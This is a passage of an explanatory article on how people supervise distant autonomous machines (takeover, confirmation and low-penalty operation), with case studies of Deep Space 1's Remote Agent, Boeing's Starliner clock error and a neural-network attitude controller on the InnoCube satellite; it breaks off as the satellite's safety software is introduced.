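# Human supervision of remote autonomous systems: takeover, confirmation and low-penalty operation

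## Three ways to supervise a machine at a distance

Human supervision of remote autonomous systems means keeping people in control of distant machines that choose some of their own actions, such as satellites, planetary rovers and driverless taxis. NASA defines a system as autonomous if it can reach its goals without external control. *Autonomy for Space Robots* (Nesnas, Fesq and Volpe, 2021) applies this definition to uncrewed spacecraft, where external control comes from people on the ground, and treats autonomy as a matter of degree. A spacecraft with little autonomy runs a fixed list of timed commands and halts when something unplanned happens. One with more autonomy plans its own activities and responds to surprises without human input.

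The operators of such a machine are the people who supervise it from elsewhere. In takeover, they let it act by itself but stand ready to stop it or take control. In confirmation, they require a person to approve an action, or a whole plan, before it runs. In low-penalty operation, they leave the machine unsupervised because its mistakes have minor consequences. Each arrangement depends on a condition besides the machine's competence, and distance can remove that condition even when the machine itself hasn't changed.

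### What each form rests on

In supervision by takeover, the machine acts on its own and a person steps in only when it is about to cause harm. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal supervises a learner this way, braking only if, for example, the learner fails to stop for a cyclist. Takeover works only if the person can notice the problem, decide what to do and act before the damage becomes irreversible. If the instructor sat in an office watching a video feed that lagged by half a minute, the pedal would still work, but the instructor would brake too late to protect the cyclist.

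Confirmation requires a safe state in which the machine can wait and a person able to judge its proposal. A garage works by confirmation when it phones a car's owner before replacing the gearbox. The car can usually wait on the lift without getting worse, but an owner who knows nothing about gearboxes can't tell whether it needs a new one. If the owner agrees anyway, the mechanic has in effect made the decision.

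Veto is a weaker form of confirmation, in which the action runs unless a person stops it within a set time. For example, an office computer may show a ten-minute countdown before it restarts, and a user who is out at lunch loses the unsaved document. Veto needs everything confirmation needs, plus enough time for the notice to reach the person and for the objection to get back to the machine. The difference matters most when the link fails, because a machine waiting for confirmation stays idle, while a machine under veto goes ahead with nobody watching.

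A robot vacuum cleaner is an example of low-penalty operation. Nobody watches it or approves its route, and if it misses a corner, the owner sweeps the corner. Low-penalty operation requires that losses stay small, which depends on the surroundings as much as on the machine. The same cleaner can fall down an open staircase and damage itself or hurt someone below. A small mistake may also add up to a large loss if every machine in a large fleet makes it every day.

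"Penalty" here means the harm a mistake does. Engineers who train learning systems use the word for a number in a training procedure. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) describes reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, and designers penalise bad behaviour. A program can crash a simulated spacecraft ten thousand times under a heavy training penalty without doing any real damage. Aboard a real spacecraft, the same program could waste a year's fuel through an error that its designers never penalised in training.

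Hobbs and Li reproduce a US military safety standard's severity categories for the cost of real mishaps. Setting aside injury and environmental harm, a loss is negligible below $100,000, marginal below $1 million, critical below $10 million, and catastrophic at $10 million or more. The same line of faulty code might cause a marginal loss if it destroyed a small university satellite and a catastrophic one if it destroyed a planetary mission.

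Hobbs and Li classify supervision by the person's place in the machine's decision loop. With a human *in* the loop, the machine needs approval for every action, which suits separate decisions made at long intervals, such as planning a trajectory. With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts while a person monitors its status and gives guidance. They think this is appropriate where human decisions may come too slowly. With a human *out of* the loop, the machine acts alone, perhaps after some initial guidance, because regular communication is not possible.

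Confirmation roughly corresponds to having a human "in the loop", and takeover to having one "on the loop". The advice about slow decisions needs a qualification, because a supervisor too slow to approve every action may still be quick enough to interrupt a bad one. Bad actions are rarer and may take a while to do harm. A supervisor too slow even to interrupt them can only observe. Being "out of the loop" is also different from low-penalty operation, since a capsule falling through the atmosphere may be beyond anyone's control however serious a mistake would be.

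Operators can supervise a machine without being in contact with it by giving it preset limits, which are bounds and abort rules that they fix in advance and the machine enforces. For example, Nesnas and colleagues describe how operators study orbital images and mark zones that a rover may enter and zones it must avoid. The rover then finds its own way within those bounds.

### The timing rule for takeover

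Takeover works only if everything between the first sign of a problem and the arrival of a corrective command fits inside the time to harm, which runs from that first sign to damage that nobody can undo. As an inequality:

downlink time + noticing + deciding + waiting for contact + uplink time < time to harm

Downlink time is how long the machine's data take to reach the operators, and uplink time is how long the command takes to reach the machine. Neither can be shorter than the light time, the time a radio signal needs to travel one way. Downlink time can be much longer if the operators need a large image or map and the data rate is low. The wait for contact may come before the downlink, before the uplink, or both.

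When Mars is 225 million kilometres away, a radio signal travelling at about 300,000 kilometres a second takes 750 seconds, or 12.5 minutes, to cross the distance. If the channel is open the whole time, and the operators notice a fault five minutes after the data arrive and take another ten to settle on a command, the command reaches the rover 40 minutes after the trouble began. That is soon enough for a battery that will run flat tomorrow, but far too late for a rover that is sliding down a slope. Quicker operators would not change this, because the signals alone take 25 minutes. The one-way signal time varies from roughly four to 24 minutes as the planets move, according to Eurasia Review's *Spacecraft Cannot Wait For Earth, Their Authority Must Be Decided Before Launch*, and even the shortest delay is too long to help the sliding rover.

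The light time to a satellite 550 kilometres up is a few thousandths of a second, which is negligible here. But the satellite circles the Earth in about 95 minutes and is above the horizon of any one ground station for at most 12 of them, a period called a ground pass. If a fault appears just as a pass ends, the operators learn of it about 83 minutes later, when the next pass begins. If they again need 15 minutes to notice and decide, that pass ends before the command is ready, and they send it on the following pass, close to three hours after the fault. The delay can be longer still, because the Earth turns about 24 degrees during each orbit and after a few orbits carries the station out of reach for hours.

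On these figures, the satellite overhead takes longer to rescue than the rover on Mars, though the comparison favors Mars because it assumes an open channel. Nesnas and colleagues note that the Galileo and Cassini spacecraft, which explored Jupiter and Saturn, could run unattended for up to 14 days between scheduled contacts. More ground stations or relay satellites can shorten the wait for contact, but not the time a signal takes to travel at the speed of light.

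Engineers apply the same reasoning in practice. Casasco (2026), who heads a guidance and control section at the European Space Agency, writes in *Current and future developments of on-board autonomy in GNC systems at ESA* that autonomy was first used on missions where the control loop through the ground could be too slow for the spacecraft. Casasco adds that restricted links and low data rates create the same need for autonomy as long delays.

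Even with people aboard and the Earth nearby, the wait for contact can be the largest part of the delay. On 6 April 2026 Orion, the spacecraft of NASA's crewed Artemis II mission, passed behind the Moon. Before the flyby, NASA (2026) explained that the Moon would block radio signals between Orion and the Deep Space Network, and that Orion would make its closest approach, 4,070 miles above the surface, shortly after the loss of signal. *Artemis II crew head back towards Earth after completing record-breaking lunar flyby* (De Ruiter, 2026) reported that mission control regained contact after an expected gap of about 40 minutes. A signal from the Moon takes little more than a second to arrive, yet during the gap only the crew, and not Houston, could have taken over. A gap is much easier to manage when its timing is known beforehand, as it was here, because planners can decide in advance what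 should happen during it.

### Safe mode and the time to wait

Operators have run rovers on Mars for more than two decades, mostly by sending instructions and looking at the results later. They cannot intervene in time to catch a sliding rover, but they can work this way because a rover can usually stop safely.

Spacecraft designers provide this ability through safe mode, a minimal state in which the spacecraft keeps power and communication secure and waits for instructions. ECSS's *Space segment operability* (2025), a standard that the European Space Agency maintains with national agencies and industry associations, defines safe mode more strictly. It must guarantee the spacecraft's safety and give operators permanent communication for the recovery. The spacecraft must also be able to stay in safe mode without help for significantly longer than the ground's reaction time. For deep-space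 missions, ECSS recommends at least ten days plus the longest solar conjunction, the period when the Sun lies close to the line between the spacecraft and the Earth and disrupts the radio link.

Under takeover, operators must act before the harm occurs. Designers use safe mode to meet the same timing rule by delaying the harm until slow operators have time to respond. ECSS also requires each mission to set a period, in hours, when ground operators never need to react, with one figure for routine phases and another for critical ones.

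Confirmation depends on that margin. When Mars is 225 million kilometres away, a spacecraft there waits at least 25 minutes for an answer to a proposal, and it may wait days if the one engineer who understands the proposal is away. If the spacecraft is safe while it waits, it loses only time. Recovery from safe mode is a clear example of confirmation. Under the ECSS rules, a spacecraft may put itself into safe mode, but operators control the return. They isolate the suspect equipment and give the command, and the spacecraft then completes the transition without further help.

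Some situations have no such state. The analysis in Eurasia Review contrasts a rover, which may be able to stop driving, protect itself from the cold and wait, with a returning capsule, which cannot pause its descent and must keep steering to stay safe. People can still approve the plan for such a phase, but they have to do so before it begins, so their approval covers events they have not seen.

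Engineers also disagree about how far to trust automatic protection during critical events. Nesnas and colleagues report that spacecraft teams often disable or restrict fault protection, the onboard functions that detect and respond to failures, at these times because an unexpected response could endanger the mission. ECSS, by contrast, says that no planned operation, even a critical one, may require disabling safe mode, and it allows disabling it only as a last resort in exceptional circumstances. Since ECSS expects each mission to tailor the standard to its own needs, European practice may be less uniform than the rule suggests.

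### How the forms map onto the published scales

Engineers have published many scales of autonomy, but these don't necessarily show which kind of supervision is right. The best known is from a 1978 report on remotely operated undersea vehicles, in which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels. At the lowest levels the person chooses, with more or less advice from the computer. At level five the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level six the person has a limited time to stop the action before the computer carries it out. From level seven upward the computer acts without waiting for the person, and the levels differ in what it reports afterwards.

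ECSS defines four levels of autonomy for running a mission. At E1, people control the spacecraft from the ground in real time. At E2, the spacecraft runs a plan that people wrote and loaded beforehand. At E3, it adapts to events by running stored procedures. At E4, it receives goals and replans by itself to meet them. *Autonomy in Space Systems*, a page from the European robotics project ADE, calls the upper three levels pre-planned, semi-autonomous and goal-oriented.

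The October 2025 revision changes these levels only slightly. It replaces the "time-tagged" and "time-based" commands of ECSS (2008) with "deferred" commands, which a spacecraft may release at a set time or position. In a larger change, it drops the 2008 edition's two separate levels for handling faults, F1 for putting the spacecraft into a safe state after a failure and F2 for returning to normal operations without help.

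The most recent of these scales is closest to the question of who approves what. Baker and Phillips (2025), in *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels*, proposed six levels, modelled on those for cars and aircraft:

- Level 0: the spacecraft can put itself into safe mode, and the ground determines everything else.
- Level 1: it also reports its own assessment of its situation.
- Level 2: it forecasts risks and devises remedies, but the ground must initiate them.
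- Level 3: it acts on faults and risks without approval, while plans for the mission as a whole still go to the ground for approval.
- Level 4: it makes and carries out those plans too, and the ground monitors its decisions on a regular schedule.
- Level 5: it sets its own mission parameters, reports on request, and the ground looks in occasionally.

| Form | Rests on | Sheridan and Verplank | European levels | Spacecraft levels 0–5 |
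|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | A safe state to wait in; a person able to judge | 5 | E2, for a whole plan | 2; 3 for mission plans |
| Veto | The same, plus a window longer than the round trip | 6 | None | None |
| Takeover | A response shorter than the time to harm | 7, if the report comes in time | Possible at E3 and E4 | 4, if monitoring is frequent enough |
| Low-penalty operation | A loss that stays small | None | None | None |

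The autonomy scales match these three ways of supervising only loosely, for different reasons. The European levels rank where planning happens but don't specify who may stop it. A spacecraft at E4 might send every new plan down for approval or run it without approval. In the scale of Baker and Phillips, monitoring "on a regular schedule" amounts to takeover only if the interval between checks is shorter than the time to harm, so the same Level 4 software could be under real supervision in one orbit and under none in another.

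"The ground" can also be software. A companion paper, *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Baker and Phillips, 2025), extends the levels to constellations and ground stations. At the higher levels for ground stations, software makes and executes mission plans and notifies people afterwards. If such a station were paired with a Level 3 spacecraft, a plan could pass from one program to another for approval without anyone having read it.

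None of the three scales includes low-penalty operation, because none ranks actions by how serious an error would be. A spacecraft that picks which cloud to photograph could be rated at the same level as one that picks when to fire its main engine. Baker and Phillips leave complexity for later work, intend their levels for education and for communication with lawmakers and the public, and concede that the levels will be of little help to designers.

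They also reproduce a scale from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that does count risk. It rates unmanned systems from 0 to 10 on the complexity of the mission, the difficulty of the environment and the amount of human involvement, and it counts risk as part of the environment. A machine that copes with high risks and a small margin for error earns a higher rating. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but it would be backwards as a guide to supervision, since a large possible loss is normally a reason to watch a machine more closely.

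A separate part of the ECSS standard deals with the consequences of an error. It defines a mission-critical function as one that can permanently degrade the mission if it runs wrongly or at the wrong time, and it requires at least two separate command actions for each one, such as "arm" and then "fire" for an explosive device. This requirement applies whatever the spacecraft's level of autonomy. Tying the safeguard to the action seems better than tying it to the autonomy level, since on the same day one spacecraft performs some actions where an error would do little harm and others where it could ruin the mission.

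### When a spacecraft has to act alone

The scales describe how much a machine does by itself. Nesnas and colleagues ask when it has no alternative, and they give three conditions that together make onboard autonomy a requirement and not just a convenience:

- Something changes, in the environment or in the spacecraft. Their examples are an erupting plume on Saturn's moon Enceladus, winds on Titan, and faults or wear in the spacecraft's own equipment.
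- Nobody can predict the change. If people can predict and model it well enough, they can write the response in advance.
- The spacecraft must respond before its next communication cycle with the ground.

The need for a quick response restates the timing rule for the case in which takeover fails. Unpredictability is a separate requirement, as Artemis II illustrates. Houston could not help Orion for 40 minutes while it passed behind the Moon, but planners knew about the silence beforehand and could prepare for it. Nesnas and colleagues give the approach to a small body, such as an asteroid, as an example of predictable change. Operators refine their estimates of the body's shape, its motion and the spacecraft's path step by step, carefully tracking the uncertainty, so the spacecraft does not need autonomy. The slipping rover meets all three conditions, as did the last stage of the OSIRIS-REx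 spacecraft's descent to collect a sample from an asteroid.

The three conditions determine when a machine must act alone, regardless of how serious an error would be. When all three hold and an error would be serious, the operators control the event through the plan and preset limits they sent before it began.

Nesnas and colleagues take seriously the objection that a mission should not trust a machine with critical decisions. Sceptics argue that chances to explore deep space are rare, that the risks are high, and that what a spacecraft may meet is too varied and unfamiliar for a machine to handle without the range of expertise on the ground. They add that signals cross the solar system in hours at most, so a mission can nearly always stop and ask operators what to do, an approach that worked very well for Cassini. Nesnas and colleagues call this argument reasonable and agree that it describes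 current practice, in which teams adopt autonomy only when a mission cannot do without it, as in landing on Mars. They reply that it assumes both that operators can predict reasonably well what a command will do and that the mission has the power, time and bandwidth to keep people involved at every step.

Orbital mechanics made prediction easy for Cassini. Prediction is much harder for a machine that digs into or drives over untouched ground. A lander on Jupiter's moon Europa would also have to finish its work before cold and lack of power ended the mission, so each pause for advice would use up some of its limited time. The assumption about resources can fail much closer to Earth too. Intrepid, a proposed lunar rover, would cover 1,800 kilometres in four years and place its instruments hundreds of times across six geological regions. Although the Moon is little more than a light-second away,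 a detailed study of the concept found that the rover would have to operate largely by itself because it could not get enough communication time for people to direct each step.

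## Taking over from Earth on Deep Space 1 and Starliner

In May 1999 NASA let a computer program called Remote Agent run the Deep Space 1 spacecraft for 35 hours, in two sessions, while engineers on Earth stood ready to stop it. NASA had launched Deep Space 1 the previous October to test twelve new technologies. NASA's Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) developed Remote Agent. During the first session, Remote Agent stalled with the engine running, and the operators took over before it did any damage.

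In December 2019, Boeing's Starliner, a capsule built to carry astronauts, flew without a crew and missed the engine firing that should have put it on course for the International Space Station. Ground controllers did not correct the error in time for the capsule to reach the station, even though it was in low orbit. Deep Space 1, by contrast, was nearly 120 million kilometres from Earth when its test began, according to SpaceDaily's *HAL Lives In Deep Space* (1999).

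### How Remote Agent planned and acted

Remote Agent took goals instead of the usual list of timed commands. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), the development team's own validation report, gives its two goals for the test, which were to spend an hour a day working out the spacecraft's orbit and to run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. An ion engine expels charged gas and pushes very gently for a long time.

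The planner turned these goals into a schedule. It started with an incomplete plan and added tasks until the plan satisfied a model of the spacecraft, a general description of its parts and how they behave. For example, Deep Space 1 needed pictures of asteroids to work out its orbit, so the planner queried the navigation software for suitable targets. The model required the camera to point at an asteroid while photographing it, so the planner inserted a turn if the spacecraft faced the wrong way. When its choices conflicted, the planner backtracked and tried others, within a time limit.

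A second component, the executive, broke each task into individual commands, sent them one at a time and checked that they took effect. A third, Livingstone, diagnosed faults by comparing the commands with the sensor readings and searching for a combination of working and broken parts that would explain both. If a switch should be on and a sensor shows that it is off, either the switch or the sensor may have failed, and readings from elsewhere can rule one of them out. Livingstone then used the same model to find a repair or a way around the fault.

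If no repair allowed the plan to continue, the executive put the spacecraft into a safe standby state, requested a new plan and resumed operations once the planner had produced it. Unlike a spacecraft under the ECSS rules, Remote Agent could resume operations after a serious fault without anyone's approval, so operators who objected to the new plan would have had to interrupt it.

### What the operators could control

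The developers had at first tried to automate as much as possible. That changed when they began to work with the people who would operate the spacecraft, as Pell, Sawyer and colleagues, in *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, explain in a paper written before the flight. The operators wanted to be able to step in at several levels of detail, and the full design let them send:

- goals alone, leaving the planner to work out the steps;
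- goals with some of the steps fixed, for the planner to complete;
- a whole plan made on the ground, with the executive free to choose how to carry out each task;
- a timed list of low-level commands, as on an ordinary mission.

Operators could vary the level from one activity to the next. They could also send commands for immediate execution while a plan was running, but no software checked those commands for conflicts with the plan.

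Such conflicts are a hazard because the operators of a machine that plans for itself don't know exactly what it is doing when their command arrives. Pell and colleagues give the example of new steering settings that make the spacecraft turn more slowly. If the settings arrive in the middle of a plan, a turn may overrun its allotted time and the plan may fail. Operators can avoid this by first forcing the spacecraft into standby, which makes it abandon whatever it was doing, or by sending information that the software uses only when it next makes a plan.

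The second way let operators correct Livingstone's diagnoses. They could declare a device healthy or failed, or mark a working device as unusable, perhaps to save an ailing data recorder for an important observation. A mistaken correction would not necessarily do much harm. If operators declared a broken device healthy, the software would try it, fail and reach the same diagnosis again, having wasted some time.

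Operators could also choose how much detail to receive, from raw readings to a short summary. A separate beacon could broadcast one of four tones, ranging from "nominal" to an emergency that needed immediate contact. Pell and colleagues expected operators to want less detail as they gained confidence. Less detail would save radio time, but it could lengthen the noticing term in the timing rule, since a summary includes only what its designers thought worth reporting.

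Deep Space 1 carried only some of these features, though the flight's objectives included changing goals from the ground, sending low-level commands and updating the software's estimate of the spacecraft's condition. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) explains that a single command, from the ground or from the spacecraft's ordinary fault protection, could disable Remote Agent completely. A small program outside Remote Agent would disconnect it from the rest of the flight software and then shut it down.

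With that switch in place, the developers saw only two ways for Remote Agent to endanger the spacecraft. It might use too much memory, processing time or radio capacity, or it might issue a bad command. They tested for the first by having Remote Agent run a script that consumed those resources. To guard against the second, engineers responsible for each part of the spacecraft reviewed the commands from rehearsals, and software checked them against the flight rules. Nayak and colleagues say that this tight control was important in persuading the mission's managers that ground controllers could easily take back the spacecraft.

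### The stalled engine command

The team had planned to build trust in stages. A 12-hour test would use a plan made on the ground and leave the ion engine off, and a six-day test would then add onboard planning and thrust. In March 1999 the mission's managers limited thrusting to about 12 hours to keep the spacecraft on track for an asteroid encounter in July, and the team shortened the six-day test to two days. On 6 May a fault put Deep Space 1 into safe mode, and recovery took about a week. With only one week left for the experiment, the managers agreed to skip the 12-hour test. Nayak and colleagues call this decision strong evidence of confidence in the software, but the shortage of time explains it at least as well.

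The two-day test started on Monday 17 May, shortly after 11 a.m. Pacific time. Almost at once, the operators saw on a graph of the planner's search that it was backtracking far more than in a rehearsal the day before, under what they thought were identical conditions. They let it continue, and it produced a correct plan. They later found that the spacecraft held a different file of asteroid targets, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem. Bernard and colleagues admit that their own discomfort mirrored the objections of autonomy's critics. The episode is awkward for anyone who supervises by watching for surprises, because nobody could tell at the time that this one was harmless.

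Remote Agent then dealt with a simulated fault, a camera that would not switch off, by making a new plan. It turned the spacecraft to photograph asteroids, and the spacecraft could not communicate with Earth during the imaging. The operators could not have taken over during that time, even if they had noticed a problem beforehand.

At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, the ground team realised that Remote Agent had not shut down the ion engine when it should have. The fault was in the executive, which ran several threads, parts of a program that run concurrently. Two threads shared a section of code where neither should have been able to interrupt the other, but the programmers had left out the protection. If the threads reached that code in the wrong order, each would wait for a signal from the other that neither could send. When this happened, the executive stopped working through the plan, which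 included the command to shut down the engine.

Much of Remote Agent was still running, so a status light that only showed whether the program was running would probably have shown nothing wrong. But before the flight the team had set up a forecast of the commands Remote Agent was due to issue, and the spacecraft sent down a record of each significant event, including messages between the software's components. The engineers used these records to quickly rule out a deliberately abandoned plan and a single lost command.

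Before stopping the program, they collected more information using low-level commands, which the stalled executive still accepted. A command from the ground halted the experiment at 4:10 p.m., according to SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), which reprints JPL's status report.

The takeover took a little over nine hours from the first sign that the operators saw. At that distance a radio signal needs between six and seven minutes each way, so the round trip made up about a fortieth of the total. The operators chose to spend nearly all the rest on diagnosis, and could have sent the stop command much sooner. They had time to wait because the spacecraft was healthy and a few extra hours of such gentle thrust change a course only a little.

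The margin came more from the engine than from the supervision. Pell and colleagues describe a case without that margin, the planned arrival of the Cassini spacecraft at Saturn. If the main engine shut down during the burn to enter orbit, Cassini had to switch to its backup engine and restart the sequence by itself, allowing for the change of speed it had already achieved. Operators with the same skill and the same off switch could not have helped.

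The team might also have avoided the takeover by finding the fault before the flight. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) quotes Nicola Muscettola, one of the developers, as saying that the team ran the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing the fault. Repeated runs are a poor way to find an error that depends on rare timing. A model checker is much better suited to this because it explores every order in which the steps of a simplified program can occur. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, reports that the group used a model checker early in development and found five errors of this general type. The developers acknowledged that testing would have missed them. Slides by Pecheur, a member of the group, add that they searched for the new fault over a weekend after the flight, found it, and recognised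 it as the same as one of the five from two years earlier.

### The decision to fly with a known fault

By late Tuesday afternoon the team had found the cause and written a correction. In about ten hours overnight, the team designed and tested a six-hour experiment to cover the remaining objectives. On Wednesday the mission's managers approved the experiment but rejected the correction because it had not been tested enough.

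The decision to leave the flaw uncorrected followed a policy the developers had already adopted, because any repair would change a program that had been through many rounds of tests, and near the flight there was no time to repeat them. A review board had turned down 18 of 66 proposed changes, including six of the last ten. Ground tests suggested that the fault was very unlikely to recur within six hours, the team had a procedure ready in case it did, and the operators had stopped the program safely the day before. An untested correction might have failed in a way that nobody had seen. It was reasonable to fly with the flaw because the operators could take over, and the managers, whose approval was a form of confirmation, decided which version flew.

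On Friday 21 May the operators simulated three more failures. Rayman (1999), in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log*, reports that Remote Agent reactivated an electronics unit, correctly identified a sensor as faulty rather than the device it measured, and switched to a control mode that did not need a stuck thruster. A real fault then occurred when a message confirming one of the steps before engine start never reached Remote Agent, which sent the engine no further commands and continued with the rest of its plan. Its record of the engine's state was now wrong, but this did no harm. Bernard and colleagues never found out why the message went missing, but they note that resending such readings at intervals would have avoided the problem.

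By the team's count, the first session met about 70 percent of the experiment's objectives and the second completed the rest. The objectives were a list of abilities to demonstrate, such as planning on board and replanning after a failure, so meeting them all is not a measure of reliability. Remote Agent's reliability record is short and mixed. JPL counts 29 hours for the first session, but the executive had stalled for at least the last nine. Over the two sessions, Remote Agent handled all four simulated failures, but two unplanned software faults each kept it from commanding the ion engine as intended. Neither fault was in the planner, the component mission staff trusted least.

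### Starliner's wrong clock

Starliner lifted off on an Atlas V rocket on 20 December 2019. After separating from the rocket, it was to make several manoeuvres at times set by an onboard mission timer. After an independent review, NASA explained that a coding error had made the capsule copy its time from the rocket before the terminal count, the last part of the countdown, when the rocket sets the correct launch time. Starliner therefore separated with the wrong time, ran the wrong part of its schedule and did not make the burn that should have put it into its planned orbit. NASASpaceflight (2024) reports that the capsule ended up in a safe orbit, but it did not make its planned rendezvous and docking with the station.

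For Starliner, the harm in the timing rule was the missed docking, since the capsule survived. Signals take almost no time to reach low orbit, so the delay had to come from noticing the problem, deciding what to do or getting a command through.

A fault is especially hard to notice when the clock is wrong. The software performs each step when its clock reaches the scheduled time, so comparing the schedule with that clock doesn't reveal the error. Operators need an independent record of the time, which people on the ground have, but even then the clearest sign of trouble is a manoeuvre that doesn't happen. On Deep Space 1 the first sign was also a missing event. The engine didn't shut down when expected, but operators still had hours to respond. On Starliner the missing event was the burn on which the docking depended. If operators first learned of the fault from the missed burn, most of the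 time to harm had passed before they could begin to respond.

An automatic check could have acted sooner by comparing the capsule's clock with the rocket's once the terminal count had begun. A preset limit on the difference should have exposed the mismatch while both were still on the ground, where the launch team could stop the countdown and wait safely.

Boeing and NASA corrected another software fault on the same flight before it had any effect. After the clock error, they checked the software for other phases of the mission and found a fault affecting the disposal burn, the firing that sends the service module away after the crew capsule separates from it for the return to Earth. That code would not run until the end of the flight, so the operators could look for and correct the error while the capsule stayed in orbit.

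### When the supervisor is on board

Astronauts aboard Starliner would have had a better chance of saving the docking than people on the ground. A crew needs no radio link to its own spacecraft, so the timing rule would include only the time to notice the problem and decide what to do, with no downlink, uplink or wait for contact. A crew that knew the launch timeline might have noticed that the expected push from the thrusters had not come, and fired them by hand. But if the cockpit displays took their time from the faulty clock, they would have shown the same wrong schedule. The size of the crew's advantage depends on how quickly they could have worked out that the clock was wrong.

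Engineers and astronauts have argued about manual control since the start of human spaceflight. *Past, present and future implications of human supervisory control in space missions* (Sim, Cummings and Smith, 2008) describes how Apollo's engineers first imagined a spacecraft so automatic that the crew would only have to decide whether to abort in an emergency. The astronauts fought for more control, but full manual control threatened to overload them.

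NASA had never tried the Space Shuttle's automatic landing system in flight, because it had only a few Shuttles and judged the risk too high. Pilots also felt that handing over the landing would leave them less aware of what the vehicle was doing. Keeping pilots trained to land the Shuttle was expensive. Each pilot typically made 600 practice landings in a training aircraft before a first spaceflight, and commanders usually made several thousand. Some of that training prepared them for automation failures, and Sim and colleagues point out that people lose skill when automation does most of the work. Psychologists study the same difficulty in drivers who must take over from automated cars.

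A pilot's intervention can also make things worse. During a 1977 Shuttle test flight, the pilot's corrections amplified an oscillation instead of damping it. Engineers added a software filter to limit such inputs, but the problem came back on an early mission and they had to adjust the controls again. Even in a "manual" Shuttle landing, therefore, the pilot's commands passed through software that altered them.

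By 2008 the dispute had moved on to the next lunar lander. Supporters of manual control wanted pilots to choose a level landing site by eye, as the Apollo crews had done, in case maps and sensors missed something. Their opponents thought modern sensors were reliable enough for the craft to land itself while the crew supervised, which would reduce the workload and perhaps the number of people needed. Sim and colleagues judged that the arguments on both sides were mostly qualitative and that nobody had settled the dispute objectively.

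Being on board also cuts a crew off from help. During a Shuttle mission, more than 150 people worked in mission control, and more engineers were on call. A crew on its way to Mars would have to do much of that work itself because of the signal delay. In 1999, NASA began a project to give the Shuttle's cockpit more capable displays and automate some of the pilots' routine reasoning. NASA cancelled the project in 2004 because money was short and the Shuttle was due to retire.

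The Mars rover Spirit suggests what help from Earth such a crew would miss. About a week after it first drove onto the Martian soil, Spirit stopped communicating for three days. When data returned, operators found that its computer was restarting hundreds of times a day. They made it start without its flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, and then traced the fault to how that memory organised its data. Six months later, after a wheel began to draw too much current, engineers mixed Mars-like sand in a laboratory, drove a test rover over it and found that Spirit could manage by driving in reverse. Sim and colleagues think that Spirit and its twin, Opportunity, would have failed within weeks without this kind of help. The help was slow, but it worked because a stationary rover could wait for it. Astronauts beside the rover could have acted in minutes, but they probably would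 not have had a spare rover to experiment on.

Starliner's crewed test flight in 2024 also depended on slow work on the ground, even though astronauts were aboard to take control. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* reports that the mission was planned for eight to 14 days but lasted 93 after faults appeared in the propulsion system. The capsule had docked at the space station, so NASA had time to review the flight data and run tests at White Sands in New Mexico. NASA then decided not to risk the crew on the return, and Starliner landed without them in September 2024. The astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, came home on a SpaceX mission the following March.

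## A neural network steers the InnoCube satellite

On 30 October 2025 a neural network turned the InnoCube satellite to a chosen orientation in orbit while operators in Würzburg, Germany, followed the data live. By mid-December they were letting a retrained version run for up to 15 minutes at a time with nobody watching. InnoCube weighs 4.2 kilograms and orbits about 520 kilometres up. Two universities, in Würzburg and Berlin, built it to test new technology, such as a radio link that replaces the data cables inside a satellite.

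In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) call the InnoCube experiment the first successful test of an AI-based attitude controller in orbit. An earlier project had planned such a test on the European Space Agency's OPS-SAT satellite, but it tested full control by the network only in simulation and on the ground. Operators on Earth had to stop Remote Agent, whereas a monitoring program on board InnoCube could stop the network without them.

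### How the network turns the satellite

Attitude control means turning a spacecraft to point in a chosen direction and keeping it from tumbling. InnoCube does this mainly with three reaction wheels, which are motor-driven flywheels set at right angles to one another. When a wheel speeds up in one direction, the satellite turns in the opposite direction.

InnoCube already had a classical proportional-derivative (PD) controller, which pushes the satellite towards its target in proportion to the remaining error and brakes in proportion to the speed of rotation. Engineers tune the strength of each effect, which can take months or even years, according to the University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025).

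The network replaces the formula. Once a second it takes in 39 numbers, including the pointing error, the satellite's rotation, the wheel speeds and the local magnetic field. Most of these measurements are given for both the current second and the previous one, so the network can detect how they are changing. It then issues a torque command for each of the three wheels. The network is small by current standards, with three layers of 64 artificial neurons, and fits in a file of about 105 kilobytes.

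The team trained the network entirely in simulation, using reinforcement learning. The simulator varied the satellite's properties between attempts so that the network would not depend on exact values. For example, it changed the satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15 percent about each axis. The network did not keep learning after the upload, and the operators could first test the same file on a ground copy of the satellite.

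### From live passes to command lists

The first tests ran as live teleoperation during ground passes of at most about 12 minutes. The immediate reason was that the satellite could not yet run the experiment from a stored list of commands. On 30 October the network took 114 seconds to bring the satellite within one degree of its target on all three axes, and held it there for more than four and a half minutes.

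The short passes also led the team to leave out the second part of the original network. That part controlled magnetorquers, electromagnets that push against the Earth's magnetic field, to slow wheels that had built up too much speed. Slowing the wheels this way takes more than 2,000 seconds, nearly three times the longest pass, so the team flew only the part that controls the wheels.

Live contact did not guarantee a timely takeover. Based on the published figures for the wheels and the satellite, a run of bad commands under the torque limit used in December could have spun InnoCube from rest to 20 degrees a second about its long axis in roughly six seconds. The recorded telemetry has one reading every two seconds, so an operator would have had about three readings to notice the spin, decide it was wrong and send a command. There was probably some time to spare, because 20 degrees a second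 was the team's limit and not a known breaking point, but a person is a poor safeguard against a fault that develops this fast.

Once InnoCube could run command lists, the operators sent up a series of timed manoeuvres and the satellite carried them out unsupervised. The team capped each experiment at 15 minutes to protect the satellite and its power supply. A run that began just after a pass would end more than an hour before the next one, so the operators would learn the result too late to affect it. They now controlled each experiment by approving the network, the command list, the time limit and the onboard monitor's rules beforehand.

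### The Safety Cage

Djebko and colleagues call their protective software the Safety Cage. They began with a failure analysis, a systematic list of what could go wrong and how serious it would be, and found five main dangers:

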